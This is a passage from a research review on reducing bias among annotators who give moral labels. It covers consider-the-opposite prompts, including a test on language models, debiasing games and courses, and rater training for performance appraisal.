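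In the first experiment, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points when people listed reasons, because their confidence fell by 2.3 points and their share of correct answers rose by 4.0 points. Only the drop in confidence was statistically significant, so the rise in correct answers, though larger, could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, writing a reason against the chosen answer significantly improved calibration, but the share of correct answers rose by only 1.5 points, which was not significant.

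These experiments give good evidence that considering contrary reasons makes people's confidence more realistic, but only weak evidence that it improves their answers. This matters for training data because if raters record only "wrong" or "acceptable", an instruction that makes them less sure without changing their verdicts has no effect on the data.

Writing supporting reasons did not help, which Koriat and colleagues took as a sign that people already think of those unprompted. They had not expected the group that wrote one supporting and one contrary reason to improve so little. When they read that group's responses, they noticed that the contrary reason was often only a comment on the supporting one, such as a doubt about whether it was true. Annotators given a form with one box for each side may therefore write about the same side in both.

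People also find it hard to give reasons against their own answers. Of the 66 people asked for a reason against their answer, 11 wrote only or mostly reasons in favour of it, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. An annotation project, whose raters will be in a hurry, can expect something similar.

The longer procedure may have worked better because it required much more thought, or because people did it before committing to an answer. If the order explains the difference, an annotation form should ask for reasons on both sides before it asks for the label. This is close to the competing-hypothesis task that researchers have tried with crowd workers.

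Whatever the explanation, the result is useful for moral labels because listing reasons reduced overconfidence without feedback, so nobody had to be told which answers were right. In a separate study, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had reduced overconfidence by about as much, from 6.3 points to 2.0, by training people with feedback on their calibration. An annotation project could ask raters to list reasons, but it could not find out whether this had improved their calibration, because measuring calibration requires correct answers. If a rater's certainty that a joke is offensive drops from 90% to 75%, the new figure may be more realistic or may only be lower.

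### When ten reasons are worse than two

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that asking people for many contrary reasons worsened their hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one would have seen it coming. Their participants read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814.

In the second of their two experiments, with 79 students, people who did not know who had won gave the side they were asked about a 48% chance of winning. Others read that this side had won and then said what they would have thought if they hadn't known. They gave it 58%, a hindsight bias of 10 points. People who first listed two ways the other side could have won gave it 54%, but those who had to list ten gave it 68%, which doubled the bias to 20 points.

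The researchers argue that people draw conclusions from how hard it is to think of something, as well as from what they think of. Two ideas come easily, but people who struggle to find a tenth conclude that there were few ways the war could have gone differently. People in the ten-thoughts group did find the task harder, and the harder people found it, the more inevitable they thought the outcome.

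Later experiments support this. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, people who merely contracted their brow muscles while considering other outcomes, which makes thinking feel harder, also became surer of the actual outcome. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed 4 or 12 ways in which a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently. Listing 12 increased the bias, except among people who blamed the difficulty of listing them on their own lack of knowledge.

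This seems to conflict with the results for the car experts, whose estimates improved more when they gave more reasons. But those experts had no quota. They gave fewer than three reasons on average and presumably stopped when they ran out. It can also be reasonable to draw a conclusion from difficulty. A rater who can't think of any excuse for a cruel message has learned something about the message. However, a quota of ten would be hard to fill for almost any item, so the difficulty comes from the form rather than the item.

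A guideline should therefore ask for only one or two contrary reasons. This is safer, but it may not achieve much. The students who listed two had a bias of 6 points instead of 10, but Sanna and colleagues found that this difference was not statistically significant. Requiring long justifications may also make raters doubt correct labels. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, people who had to list many thoughts in favour of the real outcome came to see it as less likely.

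### Asking language models to argue against their own answers

When the rater is a language model, adding an instruction to the prompt takes almost no effort. Lee and colleagues tested a prompt in which the model argues against its own tentative answer, and another that is closer to the question Lord and colleagues asked their readers. In the second, the model had to give a tentative answer, imagine that whatever happened by default was reversed, judge that situation afresh, and then answer the original question.

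Neither prompt helped. The table gives averages across the eight models. The last column shows the share of bias removed, calculated from the gap between the first two columns of figures.

| Prompt | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Consistent answers | Share of bias gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% | – |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% | 101% |
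| State a principle, then answer | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% | 60% |
| Answer, argue against it, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% | −47% |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% | −133% |

Asking the models to argue against their first answer raised the omission-bias rate in six of the eight, including Qwen3.5-9B, where it rose from 27% to 65%. It lowered the rate in Llama-3.1-8B, but mostly by turning omission bias into action bias. Only GPT-4o-mini became more consistent. Asking the models to imagine the default reversed worked even worse. This is surprising because that prompt draws attention directly to the default, which should not affect the answer.

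Lee and colleagues blame the tentative answer, which the models go on to justify. The two prompts that helped both put the reasoning before the answer, as did the more successful of Koriat and colleagues' experiments. But neither prompt asked the model to consider the opposite, so the study doesn't show whether giving contrary reasons first would have helped. The step-by-step prompt removed the average gap, but the models still gave contradictory answers on 28% of the pairs.

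All eight models are much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026, and within each family that Lee and colleagues compared, the larger model had less omission bias to begin with. Newer models may handle these prompts better. A project that uses a language model to label moral cases should still test a consider-the-opposite prompt on paired cases before adopting it, and compare it with a prompt that asks for the relevant moral principle first.

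## Training games, videos and courses with lasting effects

A training session can provide feedback and coaching, which a sentence in the guidelines can't. Much of the evidence on such training comes from games and videos made for the US intelligence agencies. In 2005 an official report found that analysts who were sure Iraq had weapons of mass destruction had discounted evidence that it didn't. The agencies' research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, later paid for training to make analysts less biased.

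### Games and videos against six biases

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, ran two experiments, each with its own game and video targeting three biases. One covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias (seeking and interpreting evidence in ways that favour one's existing beliefs) and the fundamental attribution error (explaining people's actions by their character and overlooking their situation). The other covered anchoring, representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks) and social projection (assuming others think and feel as one does). The attribution error is probably the most relevant to moral labelling, since a rater who overlooks the situation will tend to blame the person too much.

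Each video lasted about half an hour. A narrator defined the biases, actors acted out scenes of people committing them, and the narrator suggested remedies, such as thinking of alternative explanations. Each game took about an hour. In *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the player searches for a missing neighbour and clears her of a crime. To bring out the biases, the designers made players decide things on thin evidence, such as how to test a suspicion or what to make of a character's behaviour. After each of the three levels, experts explain the biases and players guess how biased they have been. Players then see how biased their decisions were, and do practice problems with immediate feedback. The game in the anchoring experiment worked in much the same way, but players who gave biased answers got extra practice.

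Participants filled in a different version of a questionnaire before the training, straight after it, and online either eight weeks later (in the blind-spot experiment) or twelve weeks later (in the anchoring experiment). Morewedge and colleagues scored the answers from 0 (none biased) to 100 (all biased). The table shows how far the average score fell from its pre-training level.

| Biases | Training | Drop straight afterwards | Drop 8 or 12 weeks later |
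|---|---|---|---|
| Blind spot, confirmation bias, attribution error | Game | 46% | 35% |
| Blind spot, confirmation bias, attribution error | Video | 19% | 20% |
| Anchoring, representativeness, projection | Game | 32% | 24% |
| Anchoring, representativeness, projection | Video | 26% | 19% |

These are large effects for one session, and most of the improvement remained two or three months later, though more for some biases than others. Among people who played the games, the reduction in the blind spot went from 0.98 standard deviations to 0.89, but the reductions in confirmation bias and projection fell by about half, from 1.09 to 0.58 and from 1.11 to 0.54. Among people who watched the video, hardly any of the reduction in projection remained (0.14).

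Everyone in these experiments got some training, so the figures include any gain from taking a similar test again. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) reviews an experiment by another team in which some participants watched a video unrelated to bias. Eight weeks later, those participants were less biased than just after the video, presumably because they had already taken the test. The games reduced bias by more than that, so the training had some effect, but the percentages in the table are probably too high. About a fifth of the people who finished the laboratory session did not take the later test.

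### Why the games did better

Morewedge and colleagues attribute the games' advantage to personal feedback and practice. The videos used only the parts of Fischhoff's list that fit in a lecture, along with some remedies, while the games used the whole list.

People who watched the videos learned more about the biases than people who played the games. The researchers also tested whether participants could recognise each bias and tell it from the others, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the blind-spot experiment, the average score rose from 35 to 69 after the video and from 36 to 59 after the game. But the game players gave less biased answers, so being able to name a bias is evidently a different skill from avoiding it.

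Feedback also makes it harder for people to think a lesson on bias is about someone else, because their score comes from decisions they made ten minutes earlier.

However, the experiments don't isolate the effect of feedback, because the games were also twice as long as the videos and taught rules of logic and statistics that the videos left out. The games' advantage was smaller in the anchoring experiment, and three months later it was no longer statistically significant. Some of the other experiments in Korteling and colleagues' review varied one thing at a time, using a different game called MACBETH. For the bias blind spot, it made no difference whether players got explicit feedback on their biases, or whether they played for 30 or 60 minutes. For confirmation bias, playing repeatedly with explicit feedback seemed to work best, but the result was not conclusive.

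A larger body of research also supports feedback. In the Springer Nature Communities post *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, researchers describe their review of 54 randomised experiments with almost 11,000 students. They found that educational games worked better than lectures, seemingly because players made decisions and immediately learned where they had gone wrong. But the effects were modest overall, and confirmation bias hardly changed. That conflicts with the results for the game about Terry Hughes, which reduced confirmation bias on a questionnaire.

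### Business students who did not know they were being tested

People who answer a questionnaire about bias right after a lesson on bias know what the researchers are looking for. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, avoided this by not telling students that the test was connected to the training. They offered the game about Terry Hughes to graduate business students at HEC Paris as a free session to improve managerial decisions, and students signed up for sessions spread over 20 days. In one of their ordinary courses, with different teachers, the students also had to solve a business case that was not on the syllabus. Of the 290 students in the analysis, 182 had played the game before they did the case and 108 had not.

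The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Each student runs a motor-racing team and must decide whether to enter a race or withdraw at a considerable cost. The story and the possible winnings favour racing. One graph shows engine failures at different temperatures, and on its own it suggests that temperature hardly matters. Another graph, with a different scale, shows the races without failures. Students must compare the two to see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold on race day. A student who already leans toward racing may stop at the first graph.

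In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 72.2% of untrained students chose to race, the mistaken choice, compared with 58.8% of trained students. That is about 13 fewer students in every 100, though most trained students still made the mistake. With groups of this size, the true difference could be anywhere from about 2 to 25 students in 100. The paper originally reported that trained students were 29% less likely to race, but the correct figure is 19%, which the journal's current abstract gives.

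Sellier and colleagues did not assign students to the groups at random. The trained students did better on a short test of reflective thinking, so they may have been more careful to begin with. But the difference in the groups' choices remained after the researchers adjusted for that test and for grades. It was also at least as large among students who had played within one, two or three days before or after the case, who should have been much alike. Among the 94 who played within three days, 72.7% of the untrained students chose to race, compared with 48.0% of the trained students.

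The effect seemed to last. Among students who had played the game 11 days before the case, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of those who had played six or seven weeks before it. The difference is not statistically significant, but the second group had only 57 students, so the effect may have faded somewhat.

Students also had to justify their decisions in writing. Two coders who did not know which students had played counted the arguments on each side. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07. They gave slightly more arguments against it, 1.23 compared with 1.08, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The game seems to have made students less inclined to give reasons for the choice that the story favoured. If it had taught them to consider the opposite, it should mainly have produced more reasons against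 that choice.

Sellier and colleagues conclude that the drop in supporting arguments explains the better decisions, but they warn that students may have written their arguments to fit a decision they had already made. That warning deserves a lot of weight because the written arguments predicted the decisions almost perfectly, as one would expect if students were justifying their choices afterward. Trained students were also no more likely than the others to mention the temperature, the fact that mattered.

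The game may therefore have made students more cautious instead of better at reading evidence. These explanations are hard to separate because withdrawing was both the right choice and the safe one. The researchers tried to rule out caution using students' ratings of their confidence in their decisions. Training lowered these ratings by about 4 percentage points, but its effect on the decision remained after the researchers accounted for confidence. Confidence is only an indirect measure of caution, though, and a case in which racing was the right choice would have been a better test.

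Even so, the training changed people's decisions rather than only making them less sure. It worked without any reminder, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had thought unlikely. *Rewiring decision making*, a PsyPost article by the researchers, quotes him as saying in 2018 that "the world doesn't provide cues" and that most people forget the rules in the heat of an argument. Annotation may be easier in this respect because a project can print a cue next to every item.

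### Retention and transfer

Training is useful to an annotation project only if its effects last (retention) and extend to items unlike those people practised on (transfer). Korteling and colleagues searched four databases for studies that measured bias at least two weeks after training, or that tested transfer to realistic decisions without telling people they were being tested. Only 12 of the 52 articles they found met these criteria. All 12 measured retention, and 11 used games, videos or both, mostly against the same six biases. Only Sellier and colleagues tested transfer.

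Most of the games still had an effect after eight or twelve weeks, and most comparisons favoured games over videos. Playing twice often helped more than playing once. But in an experiment that tested several games, the two that beat a video on the same biases straight after the training no longer did so twelve weeks later. Korteling and colleagues also dismiss all the results on anchoring, including Morewedge and colleagues', because answers to different anchoring questions agreed too poorly for the score to mean much.

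They conclude that there is not enough evidence that training will help people much in real life. They suspect that it teaches a trick, such as looking for evidence against a hypothesis whenever a problem includes one, without changing the underlying way of thinking. They think biases come from how the brain's networks process information and from habits that served our ancestors well, so an hour's training is unlikely to remove them.

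Part of this pessimism rests on a misreading. Korteling and colleagues write that training transferred for about 19% of Sellier and colleagues' students, and call that a low number. The 19% is a relative reduction in the share of students who chose to race, not the share whom the training helped. The objection about tricks is more serious, and Morewedge and colleagues' data are relevant to it. Their questionnaire covered six forms of confirmation bias, but the game taught only three. Straight after the game, bias fell by 0.78 standard deviations on the taught forms and by 0.79 on the others. Eight weeks later, the reduction was 0.24 on the taught forms and 0.65 on the others. It would be odd for training to last longer on problems it had not covered, so people may just get better at the untaught questions on a second or third attempt. The experiment had no untrained group, so it can't settle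 this.

Learning a trick might be enough for annotators, who need only apply the right rule to the right items, not become better thinkers in general. The difficulty is recognising those items. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) designed a training session around this problem in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*

Researchers gave 100 Hungarian university students three hours of group training on ten biases, and compared them with 54 students who had none. The trained students were in two groups, which got opposite types of training for each bias: one got awareness training and the other got analogical training. Awareness training consisted of a real-life example, an explanation and some techniques for avoiding the bias. In analogical training, students worked in small groups to find the bias that seemingly unrelated stories had in common. They then recalled or imagined occasions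 when they might commit it themselves, and planned what they would do.

Four weeks later, the only improvement was on four statistical errors that the researchers scored together, such as ignoring how small a sample is. On these, the analogical training raised the number of correct answers by about 0.6 out of four compared with no training, but it did not do significantly better than awareness training. The trained students were no better than the untrained group on anchoring, framing (reacting to how a choice is worded), overconfidence, sunk costs (continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it) or outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out). This is discouraging because framing and outcome bias probably matter most for moral labels. However, the test had only one multiple-choice question for each bias and about 50 students in a group, so it could have missed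 a small improvement.

Aczel and colleagues suggest that the training worked where people lacked a piece of knowledge. Someone can learn in an afternoon why small samples mislead. Most people already know in principle that a sound decision can turn out badly, so they need to stop themselves from reacting to the outcome, which may be harder to teach.

### A semester of practice

Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, tested much longer training. They compared 113 students in two critical thinking classes at an American university with 284 students in other introductory philosophy classes. The critical thinking classes taught five rules:

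1. Don't infer a cause from a correlation alone.
2. Expect extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones (regression to the mean).
3. Ignore sunk costs.
4. Compare an option with its alternatives before choosing or rejecting it (opportunity cost).
5. Don't expect independent events, such as coin tosses, to even out (the mistake is the gambler's fallacy).

The teacher introduced each rule with a case so easy that students would state the rule themselves and commit to it in front of the class. For causation, the case might be someone who eats a chocolate bar, gets acne the next day and blames the chocolate. Rhymes such as "Causal arguments have holes if they don't have controls" helped students remember the rules. For the rest of the semester, they worked on harder problems for different rules, mixed together so that they had to notice which rule applied. When they missed a rule, the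 teacher reminded them of the easy case. The exercises were meant to expose when someone rejects the chocolate argument but accepts an equally weak one about capital punishment because it suits their politics.

To test the students, the researchers gave them a statement of facts and a conclusion, and asked how much reason the facts gave to accept the conclusion, from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong). In one item, Moldova passes an anti-crime law, crime falls by 3% over two years, and the conclusion is that the law worked. Lower ratings are better. The table shows the average ratings before and after the semester, and the effect size in standard deviations.

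| Rule | Critical thinking classes | Other classes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causation | 4.34 → 2.73 | 4.54 → 4.65 | 0.91 |
| Regression to the mean | 4.52 → 2.04 | 4.74 → 4.96 | 1.42 |
| Sunk costs | 5.37 → 1.41 | 5.53 → 5.55 | 2.01 |
| Opportunity costs | 5.38 → 2.24 | 5.38 → 5.65 | 1.35 |
| Gambler's fallacy | 2.19 → 2.15 | 2.30 → 2.66 | 0.18 |

The class had no significant effect on the gambler's fallacy, probably because almost everyone answered that question correctly from the start. The other effects are much larger than most in this field. To check whether students had just become suspicious of every argument, Bishop and colleagues included two arguments that gave good reasons for their conclusions. The trained students' ratings of these hardly changed over the semester, so they had learned to tell bad arguments from good ones.

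Sixteen months later, the students received new questions on the same four rules. The reported effects were still between 0.83 and 1.06, but those figures summarise the differences across all three tests, so they include the large gains at the end of the semester. On the last test alone, the trained students' average ratings were about 0.6 standard deviations ahead on regression to the mean, and between 1.0 and 1.5 ahead on the other three rules. This is impressive after more than a year, but only 28 trained students took that test, and they may have been the most motivated.

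Students also chose their own classes, one of the researchers taught the trained classes, and the tests looked like the exercises, with one question for each rule. These limitations wouldn't easily explain a change from 5.37 to 1.41 within the same students, but they leave open how often students apply the rules when a problem isn't presented as a statement of facts and a conclusion. An annotation project can avoid some of this doubt because it controls the format of the items its raters see, but it can't spend a semester on training.

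### Five minutes of training online

*How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* (Isler and Yilmaz, 2022) tested the training closest to what an annotator might do before starting work. Isler and Yilmaz recruited 3,667 British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and compared 18 conditions with about 200 people in each. Most conditions were meant to make people think more carefully or more intuitively.

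Participants in the training condition answered three questions, each designed to trigger a different error. The errors were overlooking a false detail in a question, ignoring how common something is in general, and judging how common something is by how easily it comes to mind. After each question, participants saw the right answer and an explanation of the bias. They then wrote four sentences about what they had learned and read an instruction to rely on reflection in the next task. A shorter version gave the right answers but left out the explanations and the writing.

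Everyone then took a test of five reasoning problems, such as finding the price of a ball that costs £1 less than a bat when the two together cost £1.10. The quick answer is 10 pence, but the correct answer is 5 pence. The table gives the average number of correct answers in several conditions and the effect, in standard deviations, compared with people who had no training.

| What participants did | Correct answers out of 5 | Effect |
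|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.2 | – |
| Read a request to rely on reason, not emotion | 2.3 | 0.01 |
| Waited at least 20 seconds before each answer | 2.3 | 0.02 |
| Earned money for each correct answer | 2.5 | 0.18 |
| Explained each answer in writing | 2.5 | 0.19 |
| Shorter training | 2.7 | 0.31 |
| Full training | 3.2 | 0.58 |

Telling people to use reason had no effect, and neither did making them wait. Requests to be fair or objective have a similarly poor record. The full training helped most. People who took it spent about 13 minutes on the whole study, compared with under 8 for people who only took the test. An annotation platform could easily add five or six minutes to its onboarding.

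The test problems were different from the practice problems, so this is a modest form of transfer. Each test question also came with a prompt to pause and reconsider, which may have reminded people of the training. The prompt was probably not enough by itself, because people who had to wait saw a similar one and did no better. Isler and Yilmaz tested people only straight after the training, so their experiment doesn't show whether the gain would last through a week of labelling.

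### Feedback without an answer key

Most of the biases in these studies are tested with questions that have correct answers. For example, the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 5 pence, the engine will fail in the cold, and one fall in crime does not prove that a law worked. The bias blind spot is an exception, because some people are less biased than their peers. Trainers can correct people's answers on most of the other tasks, and the most successful courses and games do so repeatedly.

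Training on social bias usually lacks such an answer key, because one can rarely say that a particular hiring decision was biased. That may be one reason for its weaker record. *What reduces implicit bias in high stakes professional judgement*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, draws on 38 studies in workplaces, courts, hospitals and schools. It reports that anti-bias training can raise awareness and change what people say they believe, but does not consistently lead to fairer decisions.

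For moral labels, a rule in the guidelines can serve as the answer key, such as the rule that harmful omissions count the same as harmful acts. During onboarding, a rater could label ten cases about acts and, some time later, the ten matching cases about omissions. The rater would then see both sets of labels side by side, with the rule and an explanation, and try some new pairs. This copies the game about Terry Hughes, in which players make biased decisions before anyone explains the bias.

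Raters might learn to spot pairs and give them matching labels, but go on labelling single cases as before. To check for this, the project could test raters when they don't expect it, as Sellier and colleagues did. Some weeks after the training, it could put the act version of a new case in some raters' ordinary batches and the omission version in others', then compare the gap between the two groups' labels with the same gap among untrained raters.

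## Training managers to avoid rating errors

Managers who score their staff do much the same work as annotators. Both follow written criteria, their scores matter to other people, and there is usually no answer key. Since the 1940s, psychologists have tried to improve managers' scores by warning them about common rating errors. The warnings changed the scores as intended, but in one well-known experiment they also made the scores less accurate.

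### Halo and leniency

An appraisal form usually asks for separate scores on several aspects of a job, such as planning, communication and reliability. A manager makes a halo error by letting one strong impression, good or bad, decide all the scores, and a leniency error by giving nearly everyone high scores. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy* (Raczynski, 2014) describes similar errors in essay marking, such as avoiding both ends of the scale. Annotators can make all of these errors. For example, a rater who finds a comment disgusting may also mark it as dishonest and dangerous without considering whether it is either.

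Researchers usually identified these errors from the scores alone. They called it halo if an employee's scores on different aspects were very similar, and leniency if the average was high. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, reviewed more than 20 articles from the late 1970s and found that researchers defined and measured the errors inconsistently.

This work led to rater error training. In its simplest form, the trainer defined the errors and told managers to avoid them. *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) describes a short lecture that advised 90 managers not to cluster their scores, and other courses that used drawings of good and bad score distributions. Such training often reduced the errors. In a 1978 experiment by the psychologist John Bernardin, 80 students received either an hour, five minutes or no training before rating their college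 instructors. Students with more training showed less halo and leniency in their ratings.

Most researchers assumed that ratings with fewer errors were more accurate, but few checked. Stamoulis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, counts only three studies of error training published before 1981 that measured accuracy.

### Fewer errors, less accurate ratings

Bernardin and Earl Pence ran one of the three studies. As Raczynski describes it, they randomly assigned 72 undergraduates to three groups. One group learned about halo and leniency. Another discussed the different parts of the job and examples of good, middling and poor work on each. The third had no training. Everyone then rated two instructors on 13 aspects of their work, using a seven-point scale. The researchers compared these ratings with those of an independent group whose scores they took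 to be accurate.

The students who had learned about the errors showed less halo and leniency than the others. But their ratings were further from the independent scores than those of either other group, including the students with no training.

Bernardin and Pence's explanation was that the training had taught students a new way of filling in the form, with lower scores that varied more from one aspect to the next. The scores below are invented to show how this could happen with a good instructor:

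| Aspect | Independent score | Rating before the warning | Rating after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Clarity | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Fairness | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Average distance from the independent score | – | 0.33 | 1.33 |

The three scores before the warning are identical and high, which looks like a typical halo error. After the warning, the average falls from 6 to 5 and the scores are more spread out, so leniency and halo error both seem to have shrunk, but the ratings are four times as far from the independent scores.

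Ratings that show halo or leniency can be accurate. People who are good at one part of a job are often good at the rest. Employers choose whom to hire, and some weak workers leave, so most of the remaining staff may deserve high scores. Training managers to avoid these patterns can therefore make their ratings less accurate. This differs from overcorrection because there may have been no bias to correct.

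Pulakos adds that error training shifts raters' attention from the person they are rating to their own scores. The purpose of the training is also obvious, so students may have produced the kind of ratings they thought the researchers wanted.

The evidence that error training fails to improve accuracy is stronger than the evidence that it reduces accuracy. Bernardin and Pence's students rated only two instructors, and Raczynski notes that their paper gives little information about who the independent raters were. In Walter Borman's *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979), 123 raters used one of five rating forms, with or without training. The training reduced halo but did not improve accuracy. Pulakos got the same result with 108 students. She also cites an estimate from four studies that halo and accuracy shared about 8% of their variance, a positive correlation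 of about .28, so raters who showed more halo were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, tested both how much students learned from error training and how well they rated. Students who took the training raised their scores on a ten-point test about rating biases from 2.7 to 7.7, and still scored 7.4 a month later. But their ratings of an office worker on video did not improve. On a nine-point scale, their ratings were on average 0.7 points from those of three experts before the training and 0.8 points away afterwards.

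### Teaching a shared standard

In 1981 Bernardin, by now a critic of error training, and Ronald Buckley proposed an alternative called frame-of-reference training. It gives raters a common idea of what each score means. According to Stamoulis, they recommended these steps:

1. Raters read a job description and discuss what the job requires.
2. They score three short accounts of someone's work, one outstanding, one average and one unsatisfactory, and justify each score.
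3. The trainer gives the correct scores and explains them.
4. The group discusses any differences between its scores and the correct ones.

In this training, raters learn from examples what a 3 or a 6 looks like, and they find out when their ratings are wrong. The training need not mention bias.

To score raters' accuracy, researchers usually film people at work and ask experts to agree on scores for them. For Borman's *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1977), 14 expert judges rated actors performing two jobs. Their agreement was .97 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and their average ratings became the "true scores". The simplest measure of accuracy is how far a rater is from these scores on average:

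distance = average of |rater's score − expert score|

Other researchers correlate the two sets of scores instead. The two methods can disagree, because a rater who is exactly one point too harsh on everything has a perfect correlation with the experts but a distance of 1.

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, found that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) covered 29 studies of several kinds of training, and *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) covered more than four times as many. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues report that the average gain in accuracy was 0.83 standard deviations in the first and 0.50 in the second.

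These effects are substantial. If accuracy scores are roughly normal, a random trained rater would be more accurate than a random untrained one about 72% of the time by the first estimate and 64% by the second. The second is probably the better guide because it is based on more evidence. Roch and colleagues suggest that the estimates may differ because of sample sizes, the number of results in each analysis and the measures of accuracy.

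They also found that Borman's "differential accuracy" was among the measures that improved most. It correlates a rater's scores with the experts' and so ignores how harsh the rater is overall. Stamoulis's own experiment had a similar result. It split accuracy into four parts, and the training improved the three that depend on telling people and aspects of their work apart, but he reports no such gain in the fourth, the overall level of the scores. Frame-of-reference training may therefore do more to help raters put cases in the right order than to make them suitably strict. If all raters are equally harsh on a numerical scale, a project can correct for this by adding a constant. It can't do this with yes-or-no labels, so harsh raters will put too many borderline cases on the wrong side.

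### Practice, feedback and warnings

Frame-of-reference training doesn't always work. Silverhart (1987), in *Factors Affecting the Efficacy of Rater Training*, gave 101 students the correct scores, the reasons for them, or both. Some received this information before making practice ratings and some after. The training was generally not effective, though some results favoured giving the information afterwards. Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees tying knots and stitching. The training had no significant effect.

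Practice with feedback may be the most important part of the training. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, compared the training's components and found that practice ratings improved accuracy, especially when raters got feedback on them. The teaching content increased agreement among raters but didn't add to the gain in accuracy. In Bernardin and Pence's experiment, students who discussed examples of good and poor work were no more accurate than those with no training, possibly because their 45-minute session included no practice or feedback. A written standard alone may not be enough either. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of search dog handlers, reports that a list of benchmarks was insufficient for at least some raters.

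Annotation platforms can easily provide practice items with scores and explanations, and Raczynski's experiment suggests that raters can work through them alone. He randomly assigned 66 experienced essay markers to train in a group or at their own pace and then had them all score the same 50 essays. The two methods seemed equally effective.

It is less clear whether such training should also include a bias warning. In Pulakos's experiment, students who got both accuracy training and error training were less accurate than those who got accuracy training alone. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues found no such harm. A month after training, their students who had learned about both the standard and rating errors differed from the experts by 0.3 points, compared with 0.2 for those who had learned only the standard. But both groups started closer to the experts than the untrained students did, and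 the researchers had assigned students to groups partly by availability. A cautious project would teach the standard first and test whether adding a warning helps.

### Closing a gap and getting the label right

A project that warns annotators about "too many extreme ratings" or "ratings that are too similar" risks repeating the mistake of error training by discouraging accurate ratings. Ratings may be similar because most comments on a website are acceptable, or because a cruel comment is also dishonest. A rater whose labels look suspicious may have labelled an unusual batch.

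The bias gap avoids this problem because it comes from paired cases. Gary Latham, Kenneth Wexley and Elliott Pursell used a similar comparison in 1975 to test a workshop on rating errors. Six months after the workshop, raters watched job interviews in which, for example, a candidate started well and then faded, or started poorly and improved. Trained raters gave similar average scores to both versions of all four candidates, while untrained raters scored the two versions differently for three of them.

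The workshop, in which managers practised on videotapes and discussed their ratings, apparently removed the bias gap, and the effect lasted. But Raczynski points out that similar averages need not be accurate. The trained raters could have given both versions the same wrong score.

The same can happen with moral labels. Suppose that in the nurse example, where raters labeled the act seriously wrong 70% of the time and the omission 50% of the time, the project's rule is that both are seriously wrong. On average, 60% of the labels are then correct. A warning could close the gap by lowering the first figure to 50%, which would leave 50% of the labels correct, or by raising the second to 70%, which would make 70% correct. The gap is zero in both cases, so it doesn't show which happened. Raters can learn which result to aim for from scored examples, but not from a guideline saying that acts and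 omissions "count the same".

### Who writes the examples

Scored examples also reflect the judgments of whoever scored them. Bernardin and Buckley openly wanted employers to identify "idiosyncratic" raters, whose standards differed from the organisation's, and use the training to teach them the organisation's standards. Stamoulis tested whether these raters benefited more from the training than others did, and found no clear evidence that their accuracy improved more.

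An employer can reasonably decide what counts as good work in its own business, but it is harder to say who should decide what counts as a serious wrong. If the experts who score a project's examples share an omission bias they have never noticed, their agreement with each other won't protect against it. Raters who learn from the examples will pick up the same bias, and the project will record this as a gain in accuracy. A rater without the bias would appear inaccurate and would be the first to be retrained.

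How serious this is depends on what the labels are for. If a company wants annotators to apply its content policy, the people who wrote the policy are the right ones to score the examples. If it wants to know what the public finds offensive, training annotators to give the experts' answer makes the labels more consistent but loses the information the company is paying for.

When a project does need a standard, it can at least check the examples before using them. It could ask several people with different moral views to score the examples independently, and keep those first scores, not just the agreed ones, as Raczynski did with his essays. It could also include both versions of some cases and have different experts score each, to reveal any bias gap among the experts before annotators start training.

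## Telling jurors to ignore how things turned out

Experts who score practice examples for annotators may well blame people more when things happen to turn out badly, as experts in other fields do. Peters (1999), in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, describes a study in which anaesthesiologists reviewed 21 cases where patients came to harm. They rated the care as appropriate 31% less often when the researchers described an injury as permanent instead of temporary. Juries in negligence cases have the same problem, since they usually know that somebody got hurt when they judge whether a defendant took reasonable care. Researchers have therefore tested short instructions that a judge could read to a jury, about as long as a warning in an annotation guideline.

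### Two ways a bad outcome can raise blame

Hindsight bias can raise blame by making the harm seem easier to foresee. If a flood seems in hindsight to have been likely, the city that failed to prepare for it looks careless. Outcome bias can raise blame even when the person judging knows exactly how risky the decision was.

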